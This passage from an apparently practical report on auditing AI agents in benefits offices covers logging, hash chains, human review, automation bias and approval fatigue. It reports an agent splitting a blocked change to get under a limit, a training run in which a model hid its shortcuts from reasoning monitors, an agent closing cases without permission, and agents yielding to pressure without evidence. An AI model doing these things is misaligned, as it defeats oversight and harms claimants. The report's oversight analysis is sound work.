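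Lifecycle coverage means recording what happened around an action, including retries, refusals and approvals. Suppose the agent proposed the £130 change, a £50 limit blocked it, and the agent then made three changes of £45, £45 and £40. If the log contains only successful changes, an auditor sees three small adjustments and no sign that the agent got round the limit. A gap in the log could also mean either that nothing happened or that the software failed to record something. Nian and colleagues do not solve this problem but suggest marking the start and end of each phase.

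Policy checkability means that software can determine from the log whether the system followed a rule. Responsibility attribution means that an auditor can trace an action back through everyone and everything involved. In the housing-support run, the chain goes from the clerk's entry to the automatic trigger, the agent and the calculation tool, and it should include the manager accountable for the trigger. Evidence integrity means that the log itself is protected. All the other properties depend on it, because even a complete log is of little use if someone could have rewritten it.

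### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Suppose the office requires a caseworker to approve any cut of more than £50 a month in support before it takes effect. An auditor who checks the July change against this rule can reach one of three conclusions: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the log doesn't contain enough information to decide.

Nian and colleagues prove a proposition about the third result. A rule is undecidable from the log if it depends on a field that is missing from every logged step that could bear on the rule. The table shows how this applies to the approval rule.

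| | Log without an approval field | Complete log, approved | Complete log, not approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the reduction | £490 to £620 | £490 to £620 | £490 to £620 |
| Time of change | 14:02 | 14:02 | 14:02 |
| Approval | No such field | Caseworker 31, 13:58 | None |
| Verdict | Undecidable | Complied | Broke the rule |

The first log fits either history. Logging more runs in the same way would not help, because the auditor would be unable to tell which history was true for any of them. The word "None" in the last column also matters, because a blank could mean either that nobody approved the change or that the software lost the approval.

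Nian and colleagues admit that the result is not deep, and it follows almost directly from their definitions. An auditor might also find the approval in an old email. But an office can't count on that email surviving, so it should write down its rules, and the fields each rule needs, before it buys the system.

The approval field needs to record the time of the approval and the amount approved. If caseworker 31 approved the change at 14:09, the agent still broke the rule. If the caseworker approved a reduction of £520 and the agent then changed the proposal to £620, the log must link the approval to the £520 figure.

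The award in the middle column is still wrong, even though the agent complied with the rule. To detect the error, the office needs a second rule requiring the agent to use the income in effect on the date of the calculation. An auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed this rule from a log of the tool calls alone, because the faulty query returned a single figure with no date. The auditor also needs both income rows as they stood on 5 July.

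### Protecting the log from alteration

Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. At level 0, someone with access can edit an entry without leaving a trace. At level 1 the log is append-only, so the software adds entries but never removes or reorders them. Level 2 adds a chain of hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data, and any change to the data produces a different fingerprint. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

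*hᵢ* = H(*eᵢ*, *hᵢ*₋₁)

Here *eᵢ* is entry *i* and H is the hash function. If a manager later changed "None" to "Caseworker 31", the hash of that entry would no longer match, and recalculating it would break the match with the next entry. At level 3 the system also signs entries digitally, so an outsider can verify them without relying on the office's software.

A hash chain alone doesn't stop someone who controls the whole log from altering it. That person could change an entry and recalculate every later hash, or delete the last hundred entries and leave a shorter valid chain. An office can guard against both by sending the latest hash to its external auditor every day. Signatures protect against insiders only if the people who run the log can't use the signing key. None of the levels helps if the entry was false when the software wrote it.

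### Tests of logging tools

Nian and colleagues support their case with three kinds of evidence, all from tools they built. They scanned the code of six open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, 269 of which they classed as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the language model. These are security flaws rather than missing log entries, but a system that accepts any input is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. The six projects include research code, and none is a commercial product of the kind a benefits office would buy.

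The second test is more useful to such an office. A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call, checks it against the rules, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record. Across 1,000 calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds extra. For the seven steps of the housing-support run, the delay would be about 58 milliseconds, excluding the time people spend on approvals. Nobody would notice that delay beside the seconds a model takes to respond, so speed is a poor reason not to keep a log.

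Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The attack set is too small to rule out a miss rate of several percent, because a program that missed 6% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of blocking all 48.

The third set of experiments concerned missing logs. While several agents work on a text, the software slightly biases each one's choice of words according to a secret key. Someone with the key can later estimate which agent wrote which passage, even from a bare copy of the text. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens correctly. In a stress test that stripped out all the agents' identifiers, it scored only 22% to 24% at identifying the agents, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives. That score is far too low to justify holding anyone responsible for a claimant's debt.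 The method also works only if the office installed it beforehand, and it can't recover a missing record of an approval or a database query.

Nobody has yet fully audited a single working system against all five conditions. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this, and they give no guidance on how complete a log has to be.

### A ledger for healthcare billing

A log can also be part of the mechanism that controls what agents do. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, June 2026) describes such a design, which grew out of work on healthcare billing compliance software. Each agent can read only the data it needs and can't change anything. It sends proposals to a central program, the meta-agent, which can read all the data and checks each proposal against a fixed list of rules.

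This program records each decision as exactly one entry in an append-only ledger. If it accepts a proposal, the entry contains the new state of the data and proof that the rules still hold. If it rejects a proposal, the entry names the rule that the proposal would have broken. An auditor can therefore see rejected proposals, which an ordinary change log leaves out.

Central decisions also prevent errors that no single agent could detect. In Sterling's example, two agents share a budget of $100,000. One proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. The budget covers either payment but not both, so the central program checks the proposals one at a time and rejects the second.

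Sterling uses the typed lambda calculus, a formal language for reasoning about programs, to prove that the rules always hold and that the ledger records every decision faithfully, whatever the agents propose. The proof assumes that the rules express what the institution wants and that the surrounding software records outside information correctly. It does not cover the ledger's confidentiality. A person with authority can override the rules, but the ledger records that decision too. Sterling advises builders to add a separate monitoring layer, because real software has bugs that a proof about its design can't rule out.

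Another gap is that the ledger records only proposed changes. In the housing-support case, it would show the £620 reduction and the rules it satisfied, but not the query that found the wrong income. An office that adopts this design would still need a log of what its agents read.

### Whether a model's written reasoning is evidence

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act. In the housing-support run, the text might include "The latest income is £1,240, so the award is out of date." An investigator could guess from the word "latest" that the agent had sorted the rows by the wrong date. However, the text may not be an accurate record of why the agent acted.

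An accident at Google shows one danger of doing so. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts, or earning credit for a task without doing it as intended, to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), whose main passage is quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model used 61% fewer words associated with shortcuts, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

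If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a similar run that Google used for comparison, the training process could no longer see the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the change. This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the figures don't show how often commercial models hide what they do. But a public body that buys a model usually can't check how its supplier trained it.

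Some reasoning may also never appear in words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step sequence. An investigator could miss part of the process that led to an action, even if all of the model's text were accurate.

The office should keep the agent's reasoning as a source of leads but give more weight to log entries written by ordinary software. If the reasoning mentions checking the interview note but the tool-call log contains no request for it, the agent did not open the note. The absence of a mention is even weaker evidence, because an agent may take several shortcuts in a run without mentioning any of them in its reasoning.

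### Police reports and their first drafts

The dispute over AI-written police reports in the United States began with the draft itself, which is simpler than the AI's reasoning. Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that turns body camera audio into a draft report. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that they reviewed it, and submits it. In October, Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) reported that short-staffed departments in Michigan were using or considering Draft One. Axon advertises that it halves the time needed to write a report.

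EFF, an American digital rights group that campaigns against such tools, investigated Draft One in 2025 using public records and Axon's manuals. It found that the program did not keep any version of the draft after the officer copied the text and closed the window. An Axon product manager had said this was by design, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

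According to EFF, Draft One's audit log recorded only when an officer requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings. A supervisor could learn from it that an officer had used AI, but not whether the officer had corrected anything. Suppose a report contains the sentence "The subject made a threatening gesture". The program processes only sound, so the officer may have added this from memory or the model may have inferred it from the conversation. EFF points out that an officer whose testimony contradicts the report could blame the AI, and nobody could disprove it.

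Another Axon employee argued that police who type reports in a word processor don't have to save every draft either. The comparison is weak, because the officer who signs a typed report also wrote its drafts, while an AI-generated first draft comes from a model that was not at the scene. Axon evidently saw value in comparing the draft with the submitted report, since Axon (2025) describes a process in which a language model assesses the changes between them, with a filter to remove personal information. The company planned to delete the resulting summaries after seven years.

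California has since required police departments to keep the first draft of any report written with AI for as long as they keep the report. The governor signed this requirement into law as part of Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* describes the bill as the first state law requiring police to disclose their use of generative AI in writing reports. Each report must name the AI program and carry the officer's signature. The department must also maintain an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which video or audio it worked from.

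Together, these requirements let a defence lawyer or judge compare the recording with the first draft to find the model's mistakes, and the first draft with the signed report to see what the officer changed.

The worry that lawyers would attack officers over errors the officers had already corrected was reasonable. According to CalMatters, the law addresses it by counting only the official report as the officer's statement. This removes much of the excuse for discarding drafts.

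The law has gaps, though. Amendments narrowed the audit trail and limited some duties to first drafts and official reports (California Legislature, 2025). Another of the Legislature's analyses of the bill defines a first draft as the "initial document or narrative produced solely by AI". If an officer discards that draft and generates another, the department may be able to comply by keeping only the discarded one. The differences between it and the final report would then include both the changes the model made in the second draft and the officer's edits. The audit trail also doesn't have to include the model's version or instructions, so it may be hard to tell whether an update caused a new kind of error.

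EFF's finding that drafts always disappear is out of date because Axon has changed the product. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) includes an "Original AI-generated draft retention report". The Californian law doesn't bind the departments in Michigan, where whether a first draft survives may depend on local policy and settings.

### The cost to privacy

An audit trail that stores the full text of every document an agent reads is also a second copy of people's files. If the agent reads 30 documents at each review and reviews a claim ten times a year, the log gains 300 copies of documents about one claimant each year. Someone who can search the log could find the new address of a woman who has left a violent partner without opening her restricted file. The log therefore needs access rules at least as strict as those on the records it copies.

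Nian and colleagues recognise that detailed logs can conflict with data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should hold no more personal data than it needs. They suggest redaction, encryption and selective recording, but have not shown which of these preserve enough detail for an audit.

An office can divide the log in two. The first part holds times, step numbers, model versions, approvals, references to particular versions of records, and the chain of hashes. The second holds any text that the office can't retrieve from the original records, such as the model's output, encrypted with a separate key for each claimant. When the office no longer needs that text, it destroys the key. This makes the text unreadable but leaves the chain of hashes intact, so an auditor can still see that the run took place.

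A reference to an old income row is useless if the database deletes the row before the log expires, so the rows and the log need the same retention period. Hashes can also reveal simple facts. Someone with the hash of a monthly income could hash every whole number of pounds up to 5,000 and see which one matched. Adding a long random value to the figure before hashing it prevents this, provided the office stores the random value with the encrypted text and destroys both together.

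The retention period should depend on what the agent did. The log of a search that changed nothing can be deleted fairly soon, unless someone relied on the result. If the agent cut a claimant's support, the office should keep the log at least until the claimant can no longer challenge the cut, and longer if a challenge is under way. Some offices will have less choice, because EU law requires logging for high-risk systems.

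### When logs are public records

Whether outsiders can obtain a log depends on local law and on what the log contains. California exempts police narratives from public disclosure, so the first drafts that its new law preserves will mainly help courts and defence lawyers. EFF still obtained a log of one officer's use of Draft One from a Californian department. Elsewhere, some departments released their Draft One settings and others treated them as exempt. Fees were another obstacle, and EFF cut one request to ten reports after seeing the estimated price.

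How an office labels its records can matter as much as the law. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list their AI-written reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required officers to mention the program, Draft One, at the end of each report, and by searching for that name it found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. A benefits office could do better with a searchable field that its software fills in automatically.

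Public access gives managers a reason to keep fewer records, as the remark about disclosure headaches suggests, because nobody can request a deleted draft. A legal duty to keep the record would prevent this without requiring the office to publish people's files. The claimant in the housing-support case needs the log of their own run, while a journalist or researcher can learn much from totals, such as how many cuts the agent proposed, how many a caseworker refused and how many the office later reversed. Britain's transparency register describes tools, not individual runs, so these totals would have to come from the office's logs.

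## What human review can and cannot catch

Human review means a person checks a model's output or proposed action and has the power to change or reject it. A log may show that a caseworker approved a cut in housing support, but not whether they compared the two income figures on file first. The value of review depends on how many mistakes reviewers find, which experiments in 2025 and 2026 have begun to measure.

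The main obstacle to effective human review is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it leads people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to act on its wrong advice. The size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. An office therefore can't assume that its reviewers will perform like those studied elsewhere.

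### Four forms of review

| Form of review | In the housing-support case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every output | A caseworker approves each change to an award | Attention fades when nearly every change is right |
| Approving only risky actions | A caseworker approves cuts of more than £50 a month | A harmful change can look routine |
| Checking samples afterwards | An auditor re-examines 300 of last month's changes | Claimants outside the sample get no help |
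| Hearing appeals | An officer reconsiders the cut when the claimant objects | Many people never object |

Only human approval before sending can stop an incorrect letter from going out. Checking a sample of cases is better for measuring how often the system is wrong. An appeal can bring in facts the office never had.

A low number of appeals is weak evidence that decisions are right. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). When nobody responds, the court can grant the creditor a default judgment after staff have checked the papers. The researchers audited 188 cases that ended this way and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum.

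### What a reviewer needs

No AI was involved in those judgments, and lack of time probably explains many of the mistakes. The court's research attorneys spend an average of about four minutes on a case, and in that time they have to verify more than a dozen requirements. A case file has about 55 pages, so they have just over four seconds a page.

A reviewer also needs access to the source records. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can independently see what is happening in it. In the housing-support case, the caseworker should therefore be able to open the income table and the interview note without asking the agent for them.

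A competent reviewer must know the work as well as the software. A caseworker who doesn't know that the effective date decides which income counts could look at both rows and still approve the wrong one. A caseworker must also be able to refuse a change without first persuading a manager.

Finally, the office must not punish people for being slow. If it ranks staff by the number of reviews they close, someone who opens every interview note will rank low. Counting clicks or keystrokes is no better, because someone reading carefully may not click or type for minutes. Whether a rushed approval counts as meaningful human involvement is also a legal question, but an approval without these conditions is unlikely to catch many errors.

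### The errors that remain

Suppose a share *e* of a model's outputs is wrong and reviewers catch a share *d* of the wrong ones. The share that gets through is

*e*(1 − *d*)

In the asylum pilot, specialists removed 9% of the summaries. If 9% of outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of those, 2.7% remain wrong, or 270 in 10,000 cases. Reviewers can also introduce errors. If they wrongly change 2% of the correct outputs, that adds 1.8 percentage points (0.91 × 0.02), for a total of about 450 wrong outputs in 10,000 cases.

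Checking a random sample of approved cases helps an office estimate how many errors review missed. If auditors find no errors in 300 cases, the error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. If the auditors catch only 70% of errors, that upper limit rises to about 1.4%.

A review sample with no errors is weak evidence about small groups. If 2% of claimants use an interpreter, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Finding no errors in those six cases is compatible with an error rate of up to 39% in that group, because at that rate six cases would all be error-free about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). To measure the error rate for people who use interpreters, an office has to draw a separate, larger sample of their cases.

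To measure *d*, the office needs mistakes it already knows about. It can plant them in practice files, mix those files with ordinary work and count how many of the mistakes reviewers correct. If they correct 70 out of 100, *d* is probably between 60% and 78%. The practice files must use dummy claimants so that a missed mistake can't affect anyone's payment.

### The time that remains

Review also reduces the savings that led the office to buy the software:

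net time saved = gross time saved − checking − repair

Suppose a model's draft saves a caseworker 20 minutes of writing. Checking it takes 8 minutes, and one draft in ten needs 30 minutes of repair, an average of 3 minutes per draft. The net saving is 9 minutes. If a thorough check takes 18 minutes instead, the caseworker loses an average of one minute per draft. A business case could easily make the mistake of combining the time saved with a quick check and the detection rate of a thorough one.

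Reviewing AI drafts may not save doctors time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work and changed only an estimated 8% of the content, but they did not report significant time savings. They were still responsible for the reports, so they had to verify everything, including the parts they didn't change. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their doctors. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer editing an AI-drafted reply than writing one themselves.

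### How many errors reviewers catch

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for benefits offices. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP, the American food benefit, and was asked not to look anything up. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each one. The researchers set the number of wrong suggestions in advance, from none to 21.

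On average, the chatbots' suggestions helped. The control group got 49% of the questions right, and caseworkers with the best chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, scored 27 percentage points higher. But wrong suggestions greatly reduced accuracy. On the 35 questions where at least some participants saw a wrong suggestion, caseworkers were right 38% of the time without help, 73% with a correct suggestion and 18.5% with a wrong one. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by about two-thirds, which means many caseworkers must have abandoned a correct answer they would otherwise have given.

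The caseworkers could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. They also rejected good advice, so those with a perfect chatbot still scored only 65% on difficult questions.

These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims, and the test covered rules, not case files. No experiment described here tested caseworkers on summaries of case files or on changes to an award proposed by an AI agent. The closest evidence on those tasks comes from other professions.

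An experiment by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025, examined how doctors handle errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care doctors received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately.

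For agents, the closest evidence comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and contained a mistake that failed an automatic check in two others. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect: it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

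Participants fixed the silent defect in 28% of tasks in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had performed, they fixed it in 51% of tasks in the second. Either the feedback or practice may have helped, and the study had no group without feedback to separate the two effects. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, so a manager will learn very little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

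Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on the rest. They probably spent some of the extra time repairing the defect, so the difference does not prove that the others would have found it with five more minutes.

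Seeing an obvious failure made participants more alert, but perhaps only briefly. When a task with a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, they fixed the defect half the time. With one correct task in between, they fixed it in only one of 11 cases. The number of cases is small, but the results suggest that an office can't rely on a recent failure to keep its reviewers careful.

The law students in Worledge and colleagues' experiment did much better. They reviewed real debt cases against a list of seven legal requirements, with up to ten minutes for each case. Some of the 66 students worked alone, and the rest had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which recommended an answer for each requirement and quoted the evidence. Students with the assistant averaged about 94% accuracy, compared with about 88% for those working alone, and spent 26% less time per requirement on average.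 They accepted some wrong recommendations that others would have rejected, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

| Reviewers | What they checked | Errors they corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers (Gosciak and colleagues) | Suggested answers about benefit rules | 18.5% |
| Doctors (Biro and colleagues) | Drafted replies to patients | About 25% to 35% |
| Programmers (Dissanayake and colleagues) | An agent's code with silent defects | 28%, then 51% after feedback |
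| Law students (Worledge and colleagues) | Recommendations with quoted evidence | Most |

The tasks differ too much to rank the professions. The caseworkers had no source and could check the suggestion only against memory, while the students had the file, a checklist and more than twice the time court staff get. But the assumed detection rate of 70% now looks too high for an office that provides no file, checklist or extra time. If reviewers caught only 30% of errors, the same 9% of wrong outputs would leave 630 mistakes in 10,000 cases instead of 270.

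### Is automation bias weaker in real work?

Some of the best-known results on automation bias come from artificial settings. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong, an error rate that few hospitals would keep accepting from a real product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

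*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts working outside their usual field. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks that matched their real jobs.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot from the notes of those who did not. Copying the chatbot's assessments should have made the notes differ, so this is good evidence against wholesale copying. It does not show how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors noticed, and the result would have been the same if they had ignored the chatbot.

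Reviewers also stop many of the worst drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used a language model to count errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. It found 0.27 errors per draft in those that clinicians chose to use, compared with 0.69 overall. The remaining errors were more often in subtle reasoning, such as failing to tell a patient when to seek urgent care. Review therefore leaves fewer mistakes, but they are harder to see. The £1,240 figure is a mistake of this kind, whereas a reviewer would notice a monthly income of £124,000 at once.

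These findings make direct comparisons between the laboratory and the office risky in either direction. Experts may be more careful with real cases, but they also have other cases waiting. The court staff in Los Angeles were experts working on real cases.

### Links, warnings and deciding first

Links to the source are the most promising way for software to make checking easier. Worledge and colleagues' assistant first retrieves the pages that relate to a requirement, and a model then picks out the relevant quotes and tables. Ordinary software looks for each of these in the original file and discards any it can't find. The model then writes its recommendation using the remaining evidence. A student who doubts a date can click on the quote and see it highlighted on the page.

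The method worked best for facts scattered over many pages, such as the balance of the debt, where students with the assistant made 62% fewer errors. But the experiment compared the whole assistant with no assistant, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the links. When checking whether the papers proved who owned the debt, students caught only half of the defects with or without the assistant, though there were only six such defects.

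Explanations without evidence are less useful and can do harm. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that a model's written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the output easier than doing the task alone. "Income effective from 1 June, see row 2" meets this condition because it shows the reviewer where to check, unlike "The latest income suggests that a change is due".

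Showing the agent's steps may not help much either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that browses the web. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The researchers then designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. With 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Even so, the rise in confidence suggests that a well-organised approval screen could make reviewers more confident in a bad decision.

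Highlighting possible problems for reviewers has had mixed results. *CARE* (2026), a paper on medical summaries, tested software that flags source sentences that a summary may have left out. The three clinicians in the test, all co-authors of the paper, agreed with about half of the flags, but their editing reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points whether or not they saw flags.

Fox and colleagues had more success when their fact-by-fact checker graded the importance of each fact and flagged a note only if a critical one was missing. It flagged 25% of notes with an omission and fewer than 3% of complete ones. Each flag names the missing fact, so a reviewer can check it in seconds. If a reviewer independently caught 30% of omissions, the reviewer and checker together would catch about 48% (1 − 0.75 × 0.70). The real figure would probably be lower, since people and software may miss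 the same things, and reviewers may read less carefully when they see no flag.

The remaining option is to have people form their own view before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* notes that this reduces over-reliance in experiments. However, a randomised trial in medicine by Everett and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium*, found that doctors improved whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. An office therefore shouldn't assume that changing the order will greatly improve its results.

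In the housing-support case, a small version of this would take very little work. The caseworker would open the income table and type in the current figure before the screen showed the agent's. If the caseworker typed £980 and the agent had used £1,240, ordinary software would compare the figures and stop the change without anyone having to notice the difference.

An office can also have a person do the work and a model check it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports a study of this at Penda, a group of clinics in Kenya. A tool called AI Consult reviewed clinicians' work during visits and showed a red alert for serious concerns. Clinicians made one fewer diagnostic error for about every 18 visits with the tool. At first, they left 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, no better than the group that saw no alerts. After Penda made the tool more reliable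 and actively encouraged its use, the figure fell to 20%. This approach saves less time than accepting a model's draft, but a false alarm from the checker does much less harm than a false statement in a draft.

### Matching review to risk

People who have to approve everything soon do so out of habit, a problem known as approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect. A prompt such as "Cut this claimant's support by £130 a month and demand £260" is much more informative than "Run update 8 on claim 4471".

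*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a core weakness, and that Microsoft wants people to review only higher-impact or uncertain actions. These companies sell agents, so they have an interest in fewer interruptions, but the staffing arithmetic supports their position. If an agent proposes 2,000 changes a day and each takes five minutes to review, the office needs 24 people reviewing for seven hours a day. If it reviews one change in ten, it needs two or three.

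The Government of Canada's guide to agentic AI sensibly calls for a person to confirm any action that changes a system's state, unless the expected impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible. An internal reminder to call a claimant meets both conditions, so it could go ahead without review. A £40 cut in support would need confirmation because, although an office can reverse the database entry in seconds, the claimant may already have missed a bill.

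Under the guide, departments must plan how much oversight an agent will need, who will provide it, and how to address reviewer fatigue. The guide also warns of "automation drift", in which staff gradually come to treat an agent's rankings or summaries as decisions. To detect this, teams should make spot checks and occasionally have experts do the agent's work by hand and compare the results. The comparison may show that the staff rather than the agent need retraining, since people who only approve work can forget how to do it.

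In one of the guide's case studies, an agent meant only to draft replies and route cases began closing unresolved cases during a surge in demand. The guide recommends giving the agent no permission to close cases, pausing it if it tries, and letting staff reopen affected cases in one tested step. None of these safeguards depends on a reviewer staying alert through a long day of reading drafts. The guide's main gap is that it sets no minimum review time or detection rate, so a department could comply with checks that find almost nothing.

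Departments also have to decide which cases count as risky. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system in which a language model checks a caseworker's decision before payment and sends possible errors to reviewers. The reviewers start with the category of error that has historically cost the most. Other orders, including a random one, led to largely the same conclusions, so departments may not need to spend much effort perfecting the order. However, these results come from a simulation that assumes reviewers spend five minutes on each flag.

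For housing support, a few fixed tests would help considerably. Software could require human review of any cut in support, any new debt, and any income row entered after a row with a later effective date. The last test would have caught the £1,240 row without relying on the agent's confidence estimate. The office should also review a random sample of the changes that pass these tests to find out which errors they miss.

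### When the agent gives way to its reviewer

All of this assumes that the reviewer and the agent provide separate checks. Wang (2026) tested this in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* A language model played a senior associate at an audit firm estimating a balance in a client's accounts. In one case, the client had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the audit team expected $1.9 million to $2 million. The model gave an estimate and a short rationale. It then received a message from a partner at the firm, a colleague, a reviewer from another firm or the client's finance chief, who called the estimate too high or too low but offered no new evidence.

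Wang ran 12 model settings, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude 5.5, through 9,050 of these second rounds. The partner's unsupported opinion significantly moved the average estimate in nine settings, and the colleague's and the outside reviewer's each did so in seven. The client's finance chief had much less influence, and never moved GPT-6, Claude Opus or Claude Sonnet towards the client's figure. Hints of a promotion or a job made the models less likely to revise, and they often reported the job offer as a threat to their independence.

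The partner's effect varied widely between models. It was not significant for GPT-6 Astra, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved its estimate by about a quarter of the gap between the client's figure and the audit team's. GPT-6 and Claude Opus revised almost only towards the more cautious estimate, while Sonnet and several others revised in either direction.

In their final rationales, models that changed their estimate usually worked out the new figure again from the case materials, and only a minority mentioned the person who had objected. Without that mention, an auditor would think the model and the reviewer had agreed independently, when the model had adopted the reviewer's opinion. The two opinions should therefore count as one piece of evidence.

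In the housing-support case, an agent might correctly propose £980. If a supervisor who remembers the July entry replies that this seems too low, the agent might change the figure to £1,240 and write, "The most recent entry supports the higher figure." The file would then contain a reason that nobody had before the supervisor objected. This resembles the cases in which false accusations led agents to damage correct work, except that here the bad advice comes from the person who is supposed to catch errors.

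The study used one fictional client and had no correct answers, so it measured how far estimates moved, not whether they got worse. It also had no human participants, so it could not show whether the model changes its estimates more readily than junior auditors, who also give way to partners. Wang suggests telling the model to treat an objection without evidence as a request for evidence, but has not tested this. Wang also recommends logging the whole exchange, which would at least show whether the person or the model changed position.

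Reviewers must still be able to overrule an agent. The supervisor should enter £1,240 under their own name, with a reason, and leave the agent's £980 in the log. An auditor could then see both figures and check which one the evidence supported.

### Who should carry the blame

Canada's guide places final accountability on a named human owner, even when an agent acts on its own within its permissions. Such a rule gives a claimant who has lost £130 a month a person who must explain the decision and put it right, since a model can do neither. People may also check more carefully if they know they will have to answer for the result.

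A caseworker who approves a faulty summary is not necessarily to blame. Suppose a caseworker has to approve 40 summaries a day, and comparing each one properly with the file takes 15 minutes. The checks would take ten hours in a seven-hour day, so anyone in the job would have to skip some or rush them all. The manager who set the quota could have foreseen this.

Even a good reviewer will approve many mistakes. If 9% of the summaries are wrong and the caseworker catches 70% of those, about one faulty summary a day gets through, or more than 200 in a working year. Most will do no visible harm. Disciplining the caseworker over one that does punishes bad luck and gives everyone else a reason not to report mistakes they find later.

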